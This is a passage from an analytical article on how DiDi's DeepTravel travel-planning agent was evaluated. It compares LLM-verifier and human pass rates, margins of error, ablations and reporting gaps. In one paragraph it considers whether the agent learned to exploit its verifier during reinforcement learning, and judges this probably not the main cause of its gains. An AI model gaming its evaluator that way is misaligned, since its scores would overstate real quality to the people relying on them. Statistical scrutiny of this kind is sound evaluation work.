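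These extra requirements should have made the annotators stricter than the verifier, so they cannot explain why the annotators passed more itineraries. Annotator mistakes could explain part of the difference, since a person may miss a wrong fare that the verifier finds by comparing the plan with each tool response. But if 7% of all itineraries were failures that annotators wrongly passed, correcting those labels would lower the human pass rate only from 82% to 75%.

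The verifier's threshold is also uncertain, because the prompts allow six conclusions and Ning and colleagues do not state which count as a pass. If one of the middle conclusions is common, moving it from "fail" to "pass" could raise the estimate by many points. The conference paper omits the prompts, so it does not clarify the threshold.

### What the human verdicts support

The best-supported result is that the full training process greatly improved both agents. The table shows the change in percentage points and, where available, the preprint's verifier estimates for real queries for comparison. The human figures have an approximate 95% margin of error, which treats each set of 50 cases as a separate random sample.

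| Comparison | Change, verifier | Change, humans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B to DeepTravel-32B | – | +44 (±17) |
| Qwen3-8B to DeepTravel-8B | +23 | +44 (±18) |
| 32B, effect of reinforcement learning | +13 | +16 (±17) |
| 8B, effect of reinforcement learning | +10 | +12 (±19) |

The gain from reinforcement learning is less certain, because neither human result is clearly different from zero on its own. The gain averages 14 points across the two agents, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The real margins may be smaller if every agent received the same 50 queries.

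For both agents, the human-judged pass rate rose slightly more than the verifier's, so they probably did not improve mainly by learning to exploit the verifier, though some exploitation is still possible.

In a separate study of 50 real cases, annotators found factual errors in up to half of the itineraries before reinforcement learning and in fewer than 20% afterwards. The verifier's comparison with tool responses may explain the drop. When Ning and colleagues trained the 8B agent without that comparison, its human pass rate was 58%, the same as before reinforcement learning. When they removed the whole-itinerary check instead, the rate was 66%. The complete system reached 70%, which is six more cases out of 50 than the first version and two more than the second.

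The claim that DeepTravel-32B outperforms DeepSeek-R1 is weaker. DeepTravel-32B leads by 10 points in the human grades, with a margin of error of about 16 points. It also leads by about 10 points in the verifier's grades, with a sampling margin of less than 2. But only DeepTravel-32B learned from this verifier's scores through reinforcement learning, so the verifier's error rates may differ between the two agents. DeepTravel-32B's lead over o1 is better supported, at 28 points with a margin of about 17.

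Ning and colleagues do not report results from repeated training runs, so it is also uncertain how much their results would change if the training were repeated. Bui and colleagues built their own version of DeepTravel with Qwen3-8B and trained it four times on TravelPlanner, where rule-based checks determined success. The final pass rate averaged 43.98% on 1,000 test requests, but ranged from 32.5% to 50.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.18 points. The tasks, tools and source of reward all differed from DiDi's, so the average is not a check on DiDi's figures. However, the spread suggests that chance could account for much of a 10- or 15-point gain from a single training run.

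### Figures that would allow a correction

Fiedler recommends that any evaluation with an LLM judge report whether the result is corrected, the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, the size and design of the labelled sample, and whether several models share one set of error rates. The intervals should also state which sources of randomness they cover. For DeepTravel, a reader would need:

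- **Verdict counts.** For each agent, the numbers of true passes, false passes, true fails and false fails.
- **Origin of the labelled cases.** The shares of real and synthetic queries, their difficulty, and whether every agent received the same ones.
- **Labelling procedure.** How many people judged each case, whether they could see the verifier's verdict, and which cases the double-check covered.
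- **Rule for a human pass.** How many itineraries annotators judged on each criterion, and how they combined the seven verdicts into one.
- **Rule for a verifier pass.** Which of the six conclusions count, and whether the prompts changed between the preprint and the conference paper.
- **Overlap with training.** DiDi's staff add failures from live use to the training data, so some of the 6,224 test queries may have influenced later versions of the agent.
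- **Number of queries behind each percentage.** The conference paper lists 222 easy synthetic queries with personal constraints, but gives OpenAI's o3 a pass rate of 37.5% on them, which would be 83.25 queries. The rates for eight of the nine off-the-shelf models in that group fit a set of 56 queries. With so few, DeepTravel-32B's 73.21% would have a margin of about 12 points.

DiDi may already have enough data for a good estimate. Suppose the 200 checked cases were a random sample of DeepTravel-32B's runs on the 6,224 real queries, and the verifier's only errors were 36 false fails. Then all 128 itineraries it passed would be successes, and so would half of the 72 it failed. Counting every pass and half the fails as successes across all 6,224 queries would give a corrected pass rate of about 81%, with a margin of error of about 4 points.
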